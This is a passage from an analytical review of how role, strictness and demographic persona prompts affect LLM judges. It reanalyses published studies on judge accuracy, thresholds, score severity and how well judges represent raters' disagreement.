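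In the same study, by contrast, every persona improved the scores of two models trained on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their scores rose on reasoning, coding and science questions, whether or not the persona matched the subject. As with Kong and colleagues' farmer persona, the extra text seems to have helped more than the expertise it described.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues reported the most favourable recent result for role prompts in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026). They combined expert roles with a request to think step by step and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. The role prompts beat the better of two prompts without a role in about two thirds of cases.

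But this comparison favours the roles, because Khan and colleagues report only the best role and the best position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. For the 15 open-weight models, they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions each, giving six prompts with a role and two without. If the eight prompts differed only by luck, one of the six would come first 75% of the time (6/8), so a win rate of two thirds is not evidence that roles help.

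Some of the gains are too large to be luck. With a role, Gemma 3 12B's score on AQuA rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. But its score without the role was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% with no role. The scoring program searched for the first token that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have extracted the wrong answers from Gemma's replies. On OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions, the role lowered Gemma's score from 85.4% to 51.4%.

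The other findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The Wharton study and Luz de Araujo and colleagues both found that a short expert label usually changes little. Hu and colleagues used model-generated expert descriptions, and the harm to factual recall shrank as the descriptions got shorter. Their claim that personas consistently damage recall is still too strong, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues found mostly neutral effects on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam Hu and colleagues used. An expert label therefore doesn't reliably give a judge the factual knowledge it needs.

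### More depth, less clarity and missed instructions

Expert roles have clearer effects when a question has no single right answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on subjects from chest pain to interest rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with no indication of which prompt had produced it.

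The average score was practically the same with no role (4.390) as with a general expert role (4.373). But the role made the answers more specialised and harder to read. The score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. On requests for an explanation, answers without a role scored higher overall, at 4.435 against 4.330. On requests for advice, answers with the expert role scored very slightly higher.

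In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) found a similar gain in depth but a much larger drawback. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, such as "as a data scientist". They added the same constraints to both versions. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

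Depth improved in seven of the eight models. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point for Llama 3.3 70B to nearly 20 for Qwen3.5-4B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. Both prompts in one pair asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The answer without a role described a generic prediction pipeline, while the "data scientist" answer dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury.

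However, all eight models followed explicit instructions less reliably when they had a role. The share of prompts on which they met every constraint fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program can check these constraints, which included word counts, required keywords and fixed closing phrases, so a model judge's preferences can't explain the drop. Answer length can't explain it either, because adjusting for length left the effect almost unchanged.

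Ji and colleagues also report that roles lead to more unsupported detail, such as statistics or studies with no source, but the evidence is weak. The score for avoiding such details fell by at most 2.5 points, rose slightly in two of the eight models, and the overall decline did not hold after adjusting for answer length. Longer answers have more room for unsupported claims. The measure also involves no fact-checking, so an unsupported detail may still be true.

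The loss in instruction following should most concern people who write judge prompts, because a judge has to follow instructions about what to compare and how to report its verdict. The loss may not carry over fully to judging. Compliance fell most for constraints on an answer's content and less for constraints on its outer structure, which are closer to a requirement to give the verdict on a fixed line. The models were also writing long professional documents rather than verdicts with a sentence of explanation.

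### Expert roles for judges

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested giving an LLM judge an expert persona. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with a general prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

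With the persona, agreement was 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists, which are the figures in the paper's abstract. Without it, agreement was 64% and 60%, so the persona added four points in each field. The human experts agreed with one another on 75% of comparisons in dietetics and 72% in mental health.

The experts and the judge also answered narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer:

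| Question | Dietetics, general prompt | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, general prompt | Mental health, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |

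With only 25 questions, a difference of four percentage points is one question. Each narrower category had only about ten questions per field, so even the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity in mental health comes from about three questions. Agreement on one more question in each field is not enough to support Szymanski and colleagues' conclusion that the persona generally improved agreement with experts.

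Szymanski and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that clarity fell because the expert persona pushed GPT-4 further towards technical answers. GPT-4 tended to treat detail as clarity, whereas the psychologists liked short, simple answers and worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client. This explanation would fit Xiao and colleagues' finding that a role makes a model's own writing deeper and less clear.

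Szymanski and colleagues also asked ten laypeople per field which answers they preferred. The judge's choices matched theirs in 80% of comparisons without the persona and 76% with it. The difference is again one question, but a persona could well bring a judge closer to one group and further from another, so it makes sense to decide whose judgment the judge is supposed to match before adding one.

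A larger experiment on judging search results suggests the opposite. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports how well a model's relevance ratings matched those of human assessors under 32 prompts. The researchers tested every combination of five optional prompt features (2⁵ = 32), including a role, so each of the 16 prompts with a role had an otherwise identical counterpart without one.

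On average, including the role lowered Cohen's kappa by 0.04. The drop was statistically significant, and the researchers had expected an improvement. Asking the model to simulate several judges lowered kappa by 0.13. Naming two aspects to consider, topicality and trustworthiness, raised it by 0.21. The last result suggests that writing down the criteria for a good answer works better than relying on a role to convey them. The experiment is from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

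*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) uses roles to examine how much relevance ratings in search depend on the assessor's point of view. It gives an LLM judge five roles, including a domain expert, a checker of evidence and a professional search-quality rater. Demographic personas, which give the judge a particular rater's background, raise separate problems that a later section covers.

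### The missing test of "impartial judge"

All of these experiments add an expert or some other fuller role. A literature search found no experiment that deletes only the words "impartial judge" from a judge prompt. The search-rating experiment comes closest because it isolates a role line in a judging task, but it doesn't test a claim about impartiality.

Because of how people write judge prompts, comparisons made for other purposes are unlikely to isolate the effect of naming a role. The pairwise prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to act as an impartial judge, avoid position bias, ignore the length of the answers, not favour certain assistants' names and be as objective as possible. Comparing this prompt with a bare one would test all five instructions at once. Yagubyan's comparison of an "impartial judge" with a "fair and unbiased evaluator" doesn't isolate the effect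 either, since both prompts assign the same kind of role.

The missing experiment would cost little, but it would need many answers. A researcher would run the same judge on the same answers with and without the role sentence, repeat both versions to measure ordinary variation, and compare their error rates and specific biases. Suppose that deleting the role changed 3% of verdicts from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. On 300 answers, nine verdicts would get worse and three would get better. If the role had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. On 1,000 answers, the split would be 30 to 10, and the corresponding probability would be only about 0.2%. On 25 questions, the number in each of Szymanski and colleagues' fields, only about one verdict would be expected to change.

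## Telling the judge to be strict or lenient

Telling a judge to be strict or lenient can change its pass rate by moving its acceptance threshold or by changing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The pass rate alone cannot show which happened. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates the two effects.

### A lower threshold is not worse eyesight

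The theory splits each verdict into two steps. First, the judge forms an impression of how correct the answer seems, which the theory represents as a number. Then the judge accepts the answer if that number is above its threshold. Right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, wherever the threshold is. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate $d'$ from the share of right answers that the judge accepts ($H$) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts ($F$).

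$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.90)$ is 1.28, $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28. The quantity $c$, called the criterion, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 midway between the groups, negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. (The sign depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to models that look for flawed recommendations, so a negative $c$ there means a model that is readier to reject.)

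Suppose four judges each assess 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Lenient | 98 | 31 | 2.55 | −0.78 | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| Strict | 69 | 2 | 2.55 | 0.78 | 35.5% | 83.5% |
| More able | 95 | 5 | 3.29 | 0 | 50% | 95% |

The neutral, lenient and strict judges are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The lenient judge accepts eight more right answers and 21 more wrong ones than the neutral judge, which raises the pass rate by 14.5 points and lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. The more capable judge makes half as many errors as the neutral one but has the same pass rate.

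The lenient prompt lowers accuracy here only because half of the answers are wrong. If 90% were right, the lenient judge would be correct 95.1% of the time and the neutral judge still 90%, even though the lenient judge would accept three times as many of the wrong answers. A developer who tested both prompts on easy questions, where most answers are right, would therefore choose the lenient one.

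Moving the judge's threshold also changes the measured gap between candidate models. Under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula for the pass rate, a true 10-point gap between two models appears as 8 points with the neutral judge and 6.7 points with either the lenient or the strict judge.

Language models fit the theory approximately. The experiments in *Represented but misread* (2026) pushed models towards one answer or the other in judgments about texts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, the threshold always shifted, but sensitivity changed reliably in only three. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) similarly reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly shifts the threshold.

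*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) provides some of the best evidence, from tests in which models checked step-by-step maths solutions. One prompt stated that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticised more for false alarms than for missed errors. With this prompt, false rejections fell by 13.9 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 4.1 in Qwen3.6-27B, while a drop of 1.8 in Qwen3.6-35B could be chance. An instruction to be strict raised false rejections by 12.3 points in Qwen3.6-35B. Two Gemma models responded to neither prompt.

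For these instructions, Mazaheri and Mazaheri report only the false rejections, so sensitivity might have changed as well. They measured both quantities in a different test, where the model had already checked and repaired another solution earlier in the conversation. The threshold moved towards acceptance in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in sensitivity in any of them. (Their test could have missed a small gain.)

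### Six personas and 64,824 verdicts

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested strict and lenient personas on small judges with a reference answer available. Two models each answered 32,412 questions from eight data sets in maths, science and general reasoning, giving 64,824 candidate answers. A program worked out the right verdict for each candidate by comparing its final answer with the reference. Five judges with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters then judged all the answers with no persona and with each of six personas.

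The strict persona is a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises missing steps, and the lenient one is a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit. The other four personas stress industrial usefulness, logic, safety and helpfulness. The judge had ten tokens in the short setting, enough for a one-word verdict, and could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before its verdict in the long setting.

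The table shows each judge's accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Other four personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 85.44–87.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 81.61–84.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35–89.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.84–88.01 |
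| Qwen3-14B | Short | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32–89.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.80–88.24 |
| Phi-4 | Short | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.60–89.88 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 86.03–87.12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Short | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69–87.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 83.62–87.44 |

Most of these numbers change very little with the persona. For Qwen3-14B's short verdicts, the best and worst personas differ by 0.08 points, or about 50 verdicts out of 64,824. The two large drops are Llama's short verdicts under the lenient persona (10.2 points) and Phi-4-mini's reasoned verdicts under the strict one (11.9 points).

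Laddha and colleagues attribute Llama's drop in accuracy to a lower threshold for accepting answers. They say Llama began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning, as if the question were whether the attempt was reasonable. The size of the drop is consistent with this explanation. About 68% of the candidate answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would score 68%, not far below Llama's 76.59%. If the whole loss came from newly accepted wrong answers, Llama's false acceptance rate rose by about 32 percentage points.

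Laddha and colleagues attribute Phi-4-mini's drop to the opposite error, saying that the strict persona led the model to doubt correct answers when it could reason. If the whole loss came from rejecting correct answers, the false rejection rate rose by about 17 points. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no pass rates or error rates for any persona, so neither is confirmed.

They also suggest that longer reasoning makes a judge more sensitive to personas, because the persona has more text to influence. The table only partly supports this. The spread across personas grew with reasoning for Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but shrank for Llama (from 10.5 to 6.2 points) and Qwen3-4B (from 1.4 to 0.3).

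### What accuracy can hide

Without pass rates, even the flat rows are ambiguous. The neutral judge in the example above accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A more lenient judge with the same sensitivity would accept 97% and 25%. On a set where 68% of the answers are right, as in SLMJury, both judges are correct 90% of the time, but the neutral judge passes about 64% of the answers and the lenient one about 74%.

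A persona could therefore add ten points to every candidate model's result without changing the judge's accuracy. This probably did not happen with Qwen3-14B, because the changes in false acceptances and false rejections would have had to cancel out almost exactly under six different personas. A moderate shift is harder to rule out for a judge like Phi-4, whose accuracy varied by about half a point in the short setting. Publishing both error rates for each persona would show whether the results shifted.

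All six personas improved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's short verdicts, by between 0.8 and 2.2 points, although the strict and lenient personas ask for opposite things. All six also lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy in both settings, by between 0.2 and 11.9 points. Each persona came in a system message (the separate block of instructions that precedes a user's request), whereas the condition without a persona had no system message. Some of the effect may therefore come from having a system message, whatever its content. Laddha and colleagues measure robustness as the spread among the six personas, which leaves out any effect they share. For Qwen3-4B's short verdicts, that spread is 1.4 points, while the largest change from the condition without a persona is 2.2.

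Useful controls would have included a neutral system message of similar length and an "impartial judge" persona, which was not among the six.

The personas also contradict the task. Under the judge prompt, the judge should check whether the final answers match and ignore the reasoning steps, but the strict persona involves penalising missing steps and the lenient one involves giving partial credit. A judge whose verdicts stayed the same was following the more specific instruction, as a good judge should. The experiment therefore tests personas that conflict with a clear task, and personas might matter more where the standard is vaguer.

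### Strict and lenient scores for essays and summaries

Essays have no reference answer that determines their score. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six judges from the GPT, Gemma and Qwen families score 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They then compared the results with human scores.

Scores allow the same distinction as verdicts. A strict judge may lower all its scores and keep the answers in the same order, which resembles a moved threshold. If it can no longer tell good essays from bad ones, the order changes too. Song and colleagues measured order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when judge and people rank everything identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The table averages the six judges, and the lenient means follow from the shifts that Song and colleagues report:

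| Condition | Essays, mean score | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, mean score | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.486 | – | 4.285 | – |
| Neutral judge | 3.345 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge | 2.733 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge | 3.572 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient in debate | 2.900 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.409 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.249 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.447 |

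The strict prompt lowered the average essay score by 0.61 points but barely changed the ranking. On both tasks, the small drops in rank correlation could easily be due to chance. The effect is almost entirely harsher scoring, which would matter a great deal to anyone who treats a score of 3 as a pass.

Judges varied widely around this average. On essays, GPT-4o-mini's typical error against human scores (root mean square error) more than doubled, from 0.518 to 1.199, while Gemma 3 4B's hardly changed, from 0.599 to 0.622.

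*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automatic essay scoring, makes a similar distinction between scores and rankings. In its data, severity matters when a score has an absolute meaning, but correcting for severity did not reliably change which judges ranked best.

### Did leniency really have little effect?

Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the effect of the strict one, measuring both effects from the human average. The lenient judge scored essays 0.086 above that average and summaries 0.057 below it, while the strict judge scored essays 0.754 and summaries 0.613 below it.

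But distance from the human average shows how accurate a judge's scores are overall, and not how far the prompt moved them. The neutral judge already scored below people, so part of the strict judge's distance was there before anyone asked for strictness, and the lenient prompt had a gap to close before it could overshoot. The effect of a prompt is its distance from the neutral judge:

| Change from the neutral judge | Essays | Summaries |
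|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | −0.61 | −0.26 |
| Lenient prompt | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The strict prompt did have the larger effect on essays, but by a factor of nearly three rather than ten. The lenient prompt had a slightly larger effect on summaries.

The "neutral" prompt for summaries already described the judge as a "strict and consistent evaluator", while the essay prompt did not. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it works against their main conclusion, since it should make the neutral judge worse. But it also affects the comparison of strict with lenient, because a baseline that is already somewhat strict makes the step to strict look smaller and the step to lenient look larger. The near-equality on summaries may therefore be partly an artefact.

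The prompts contained scoring rules as well as a temperament. The strict essay prompt told the judge to assume flaws and to give 3 or less on any criterion that lacked specific evidence. The lenient prompt told it to give 3 or more unless there was an obvious flaw. When the average is already above 3, a floor at 3 will change few scores, while a ceiling at 3 could change many. This could explain much of the imbalance on essays, even if models don't generally follow strict instructions more than lenient ones.

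The lenient judge had the lowest typical error of the three. Its error was 0.582 on essays and 0.498 on summaries, compared with 0.644 and 0.682 for the neutral judge, although its rankings were slightly worse. Song and colleagues suspect that its error was lower because the human scores were generous, which seems right. A lenient prompt would help less if the human raters were severe.

### Why a debate between the two did not cancel out

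Song and colleagues tested whether a strict judge and a lenient one could reach a middle ground through discussion. They gave one copy of a model the strict prompt and another the lenient prompt. Each copy first scored the text alone. The two then exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds and could revise their scores each time. The final result was the average of their two scores.

The score after discussion was too low on both tasks, at 2.900 for essays and 3.831 for summaries. Simply averaging the separate strict and lenient judges' scores would have given 3.15 and 3.95. On essays, the strict prompt had moved scores further than the lenient one, so this average was already 0.19 below the neutral judge's score, and the discussion lowered it by another 0.25. On summaries, the average almost exactly matched the neutral score, and the discussion lowered it by 0.12.

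Discussion itself was not the main cause of the drop. When both copies used a neutral prompt, the debate's final scores were within 0.1 of the single neutral judge's on both tasks. When Song and colleagues repeated the strict and lenient debate with each side's scores hidden from the other, the averages fell further, to 2.767 and 3.667, so the judges were not simply anchoring on each other's low scores.

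In several models, the strict and lenient copies settled on a low score. Qwen3.5-9B's copies began one point apart on essays and were 0.09 apart after one exchange, with scores well below the human average. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the rounds. Gemma 3 4B's copies stayed about 0.6 apart, and their average remained close to the human one. Agreement did not always mean a low score, since Gemma 3 27B's copies nearly agreed by the end and also stayed close to the human average.

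The instructions for revising essay scores were lopsided, which Song and colleagues do not discuss as a cause. The strict judge "may raise" a score it had set too harshly, but the lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence. The summary instructions were more even, telling one side to raise scores that were too harsh and the other to lower scores that were too generous, and the discussion did less damage there. The wording cannot fully explain the damage, because the summary scores still fell. Flaws may also be easier to prove. Both sides had to accept only points they could verify in the text, and a critic can quote a clumsy sentence, while a defender has nothing so specific to quote for a general impression of quality.

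Using different models for the two roles did not fix the problem. With Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, the typical error on essays was 0.746. Swapping the roles raised it to 1.143. No pairing beat Gemma 3 27B judging alone with the neutral prompt, which had a typical error of 0.528.

### The adjective and the rules

Most of these strict prompts combine a description of the judge with rules for scoring, so the results do not show which part caused the effect. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, separated the parts of such a prompt. They had 17 open-weight models mark coding exams from 570 computer vision students, with each exam worth 35 points. Two people had marked every exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

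The neutral prompt described a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The three-sentence strict prompt called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and forbade partial credit for code that does not run. With the strict prompt, 14 of the 17 models were off by at least 8 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero.

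Habibullah and colleagues then varied the sentences separately on three models. The phrase "harsh teaching assistant" alone changed the average error by less than two points. Adding both rules raised it to between 20 and 26. When they kept the rules but called the assistant fair instead of harsh, Mistral-Small-24B still had an average error of 25. The ban on partial credit caused most of the added error in two of the three models, probably because it contradicted the marking scheme, which required partial credit.

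This is the clearest available test of a role separately from the rules that accompany it, and the rules had a much larger effect. *Beyond Consensus* and SLMJury are therefore doubtful evidence about roles, because the strict and lenient prompts in both include instructions on what to penalise or reward. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were less affected than the open-weight models, whose size did not predict how much their marking worsened. With the full strict prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked less accurately but did not collapse. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

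### Strict compared with what

Whether a strict prompt improves a judge depends on how generous the judge was without it. When Habibullah and colleagues repeated the test on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same strict prompt made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the models had graded this exam too generously, and the strict prompt offset some of that generosity. The strict prompt improved none of the models on the computer vision exam, where they had not been especially generous.

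A lenient prompt likewise cut GPT-5.4's error on the computer vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69, because the model had been marking too low. The same prompt raised its error on the machine learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30. Nothing suggests that the model's skill at marking changed on either exam. A developer who chose the lenient prompt based on the computer vision exam would have nearly doubled the error on the machine learning exam.

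Without human scores, we can't tell which case applies. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a blog post from the University of Idaho, added three lines asking for a harsh but fair evaluator to a prompt for rating models' explanations of 400 texts. The ratings fell and spread out more, which Overton considered an improvement on overly kind scores. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B's rating of the coherence of its own explanations, which fell from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5. The lower rating may be more accurate or may be a new error, and the wider spread doesn't show that better explanations got higher scores.

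Sometimes a change of threshold is exactly what the user wants. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of what AI agents had done and a written safety policy, in a strict or a lenient version. The strict version might count any violation, and the lenient one only clear and significant violations. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost every change was from "unsafe" to "safe". For GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model than those in SLMJury, it was 118 of 200 verdicts, all in that direction. (Weng and colleagues deliberately oversampled ambiguous cases, so the rates would be lower on ordinary data.)

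These changes show that even a strong judge's threshold can shift, but they are not errors, because the policy defines what counts as unsafe. Qwen3-14B's verdicts in SLMJury probably stayed steady largely because of the reference answer, which left little room for the personas to affect them. When the standard is open to interpretation, a written policy can specify which violations count, while "be strict" doesn't specify how strict to be.

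## Giving the judge the identity of a particular rater

Even with a written policy that defines which violations count, two careful people may understand a joke equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Some developers therefore give the judge a demographic persona, such as a Black woman in her forties with a college degree, instead of asking for one impartial verdict.

### What a single verdict leaves out

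If six out of ten people call a text harmful, a binary judge that matches the majority labels it "harmful", the same label it gives a text that all ten call harmful. Over 100 texts that each split people six to four, the judge labels 100% harmful, although the average rater would label 60% harmful.

A small panel's majority is unreliable. If 60% of a large population would call the text harmful, a new panel of ten would have a majority for "not harmful" about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time. The same six votes can also come from very different groups. If five raters are young and five are old, three from each group may have voted "harmful", or all five young raters and one old one. In the second case, the majority verdict overrules four of the five older raters.

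Disagreement on this scale is normal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists agreement scores of 0.27 for a toxicity data set and 0.24 for one on the safety of chatbot conversations, measured by alpha, which resembles kappa but works for many raters. Yet the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found 48 hate-speech data sets that keep only the majority label and nine that discard disputed items. A single label makes sense when the guidelines are meant to enforce one interpretation, but not when they are meant to record the range of views.

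A single rater can also see both answers as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares making raters choose "yes" or "no" with letting them mark every answer they find reasonable. The forced choice loses information, because some of the four people who voted "not harmful" might have accepted either answer.

### The spread of views and one person's view

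Developers use personas either to reproduce the spread of human views, in this case the 60%, or to predict how one particular person would rate the text.

Matching individual raters does not guarantee matching the spread of their answers, or vice versa. In the six-to-four example, a judge that always answers "harmful" agrees with 60% of the raters but gets the spread badly wrong. A judge that assigns "harmful" to six raters at random gets the spread exactly right but agrees with only 52% of the raters on average.

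Estimating how much annotators disagree may not require personas. One prompt in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) asks the model what percentage of annotators would call a post hate speech.

### A judge without a persona still has a viewpoint

The best argument for personas is that they make the judge's viewpoint explicit. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) tested whose views a judge reflects when the prompt gives it no persona. They had 23 open-weight models rate 7,210 texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale, and compared the results with ratings from 971 people.

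For each text, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the five options with the shares of a group that chose them. The similarity score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that has to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

With no persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and men and women about equally well. In models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step on the scale. A user would not learn of this difference from the words "impartial judge". A persona at least states whose view the judge is supposed to represent, though the judge may not represent it.

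### Demographics say little about one person

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) gave early reasons to doubt this approach. It measured how well facts about raters, such as age, gender and race, explained their ratings in ten data sets. These facts accounted for at most 10.6% of the variation, compared with 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election. Adding them to the prompts of six models changed the models' average agreement with individual raters (kappa) by between −0.01 and +0.04 on the four data sets tested.

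In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models the profile of a real person and asked which of two responses that person preferred. On questions from US opinion surveys, GPT-4 was right 63.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Three human annotators who saw the same profiles did about as well on a sample of 300 questions (63.3% by majority vote, against 62.3% for GPT-4), so the profiles were probably the main limit on accuracy. GPT-4 was right 80.4% of the time when it reported high certainty, but it did so on only 480 of 3,015 questions.

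Training does not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks. Adding each rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding a meaningless ID number improved them much more. Neither helped with new raters. The demographic details had mainly helped with raters whose combination of attributes was unique and therefore identified them as an ID number would.

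Results look better when researchers measure the spread of ratings across raters. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted nine models on three data sets. Adding demographic profiles hardly changed balanced accuracy for individual raters, which rose from 58.7% to 58.9%. But when they averaged the predictions over all the raters of a text, the profiles reduced the squared error of the estimated share who found it offensive from 0.191 to 0.132. The error was 0.128 when the model also reasoned about how the profile might affect the rating.

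Their explanation is that averaging removes personal differences that no profile can predict. For an average over $n$ raters,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{model's error} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those personal differences. If 60% of people call a text harmful and their profiles explain none of the disagreement, $\sigma^2$ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. That is large enough to hide a small improvement in the model when $n$ is 1, but with ten raters the term shrinks to 0.024.

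This is correct, but part of the gain may have nothing to do with demographics. A judge that sees only the text usually gives the same answer each time, so its average tends towards 0% or 100%. If it always answers "harmful" when the true share is 60%, the squared error is 0.16. If profiles make it answer "not harmful" for any three of the ten raters, the error falls to 0.01, even if those three had all answered "harmful". Wang and colleagues found that profiles without the added reasoning rarely produced informative shifts for particular groups, yet these prompts achieved most of the improvement in squared error. Shuffling the profiles among the raters would show how much of the gain depends on giving each rater the right one.

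### Stereotypes and a moved threshold

For a persona to work, it should move the judge's ratings by as much as the group really differs from everyone else. Occhipinti and colleagues measured both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results, with the shifts averaged over the instruction-trained models:

| Rating task | Persona | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the persona |
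|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The Black persona exaggerated a real difference in offensiveness ratings by about half, and the woman persona produced a difference that hardly existed in the real ratings. For politeness, the Asian persona moved ratings in the wrong direction. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these errors as stereotypes about how each group reacts.

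On offensiveness, the Black persona lowered the judge's similarity score with Black raters by 0.074, so the judge represented them better when the prompt did not mention them. The woman persona lowered the score with women by 0.035. Across all groups and tasks, the average effect on instruction-trained models was close to zero, although scores rose for White raters and men.

Much of the personas' effect on fit came from raising or lowering the judges' ratings overall. Personas tended to raise the instruction-trained judges' offensiveness ratings, moving them away from the human ratings, and the more a persona raised a judge's ratings, the worse the fit became (a correlation of −0.93). The judges' politeness ratings had started too low, at 0.38 compared with a human average of 0.58, so raising them improved the fit. Yet only 5 of the 11 personas moved politeness ratings in the direction in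 which the group differed. A persona can therefore improve agreement with a group by correcting the judge's acceptance threshold, without representing the group's view.

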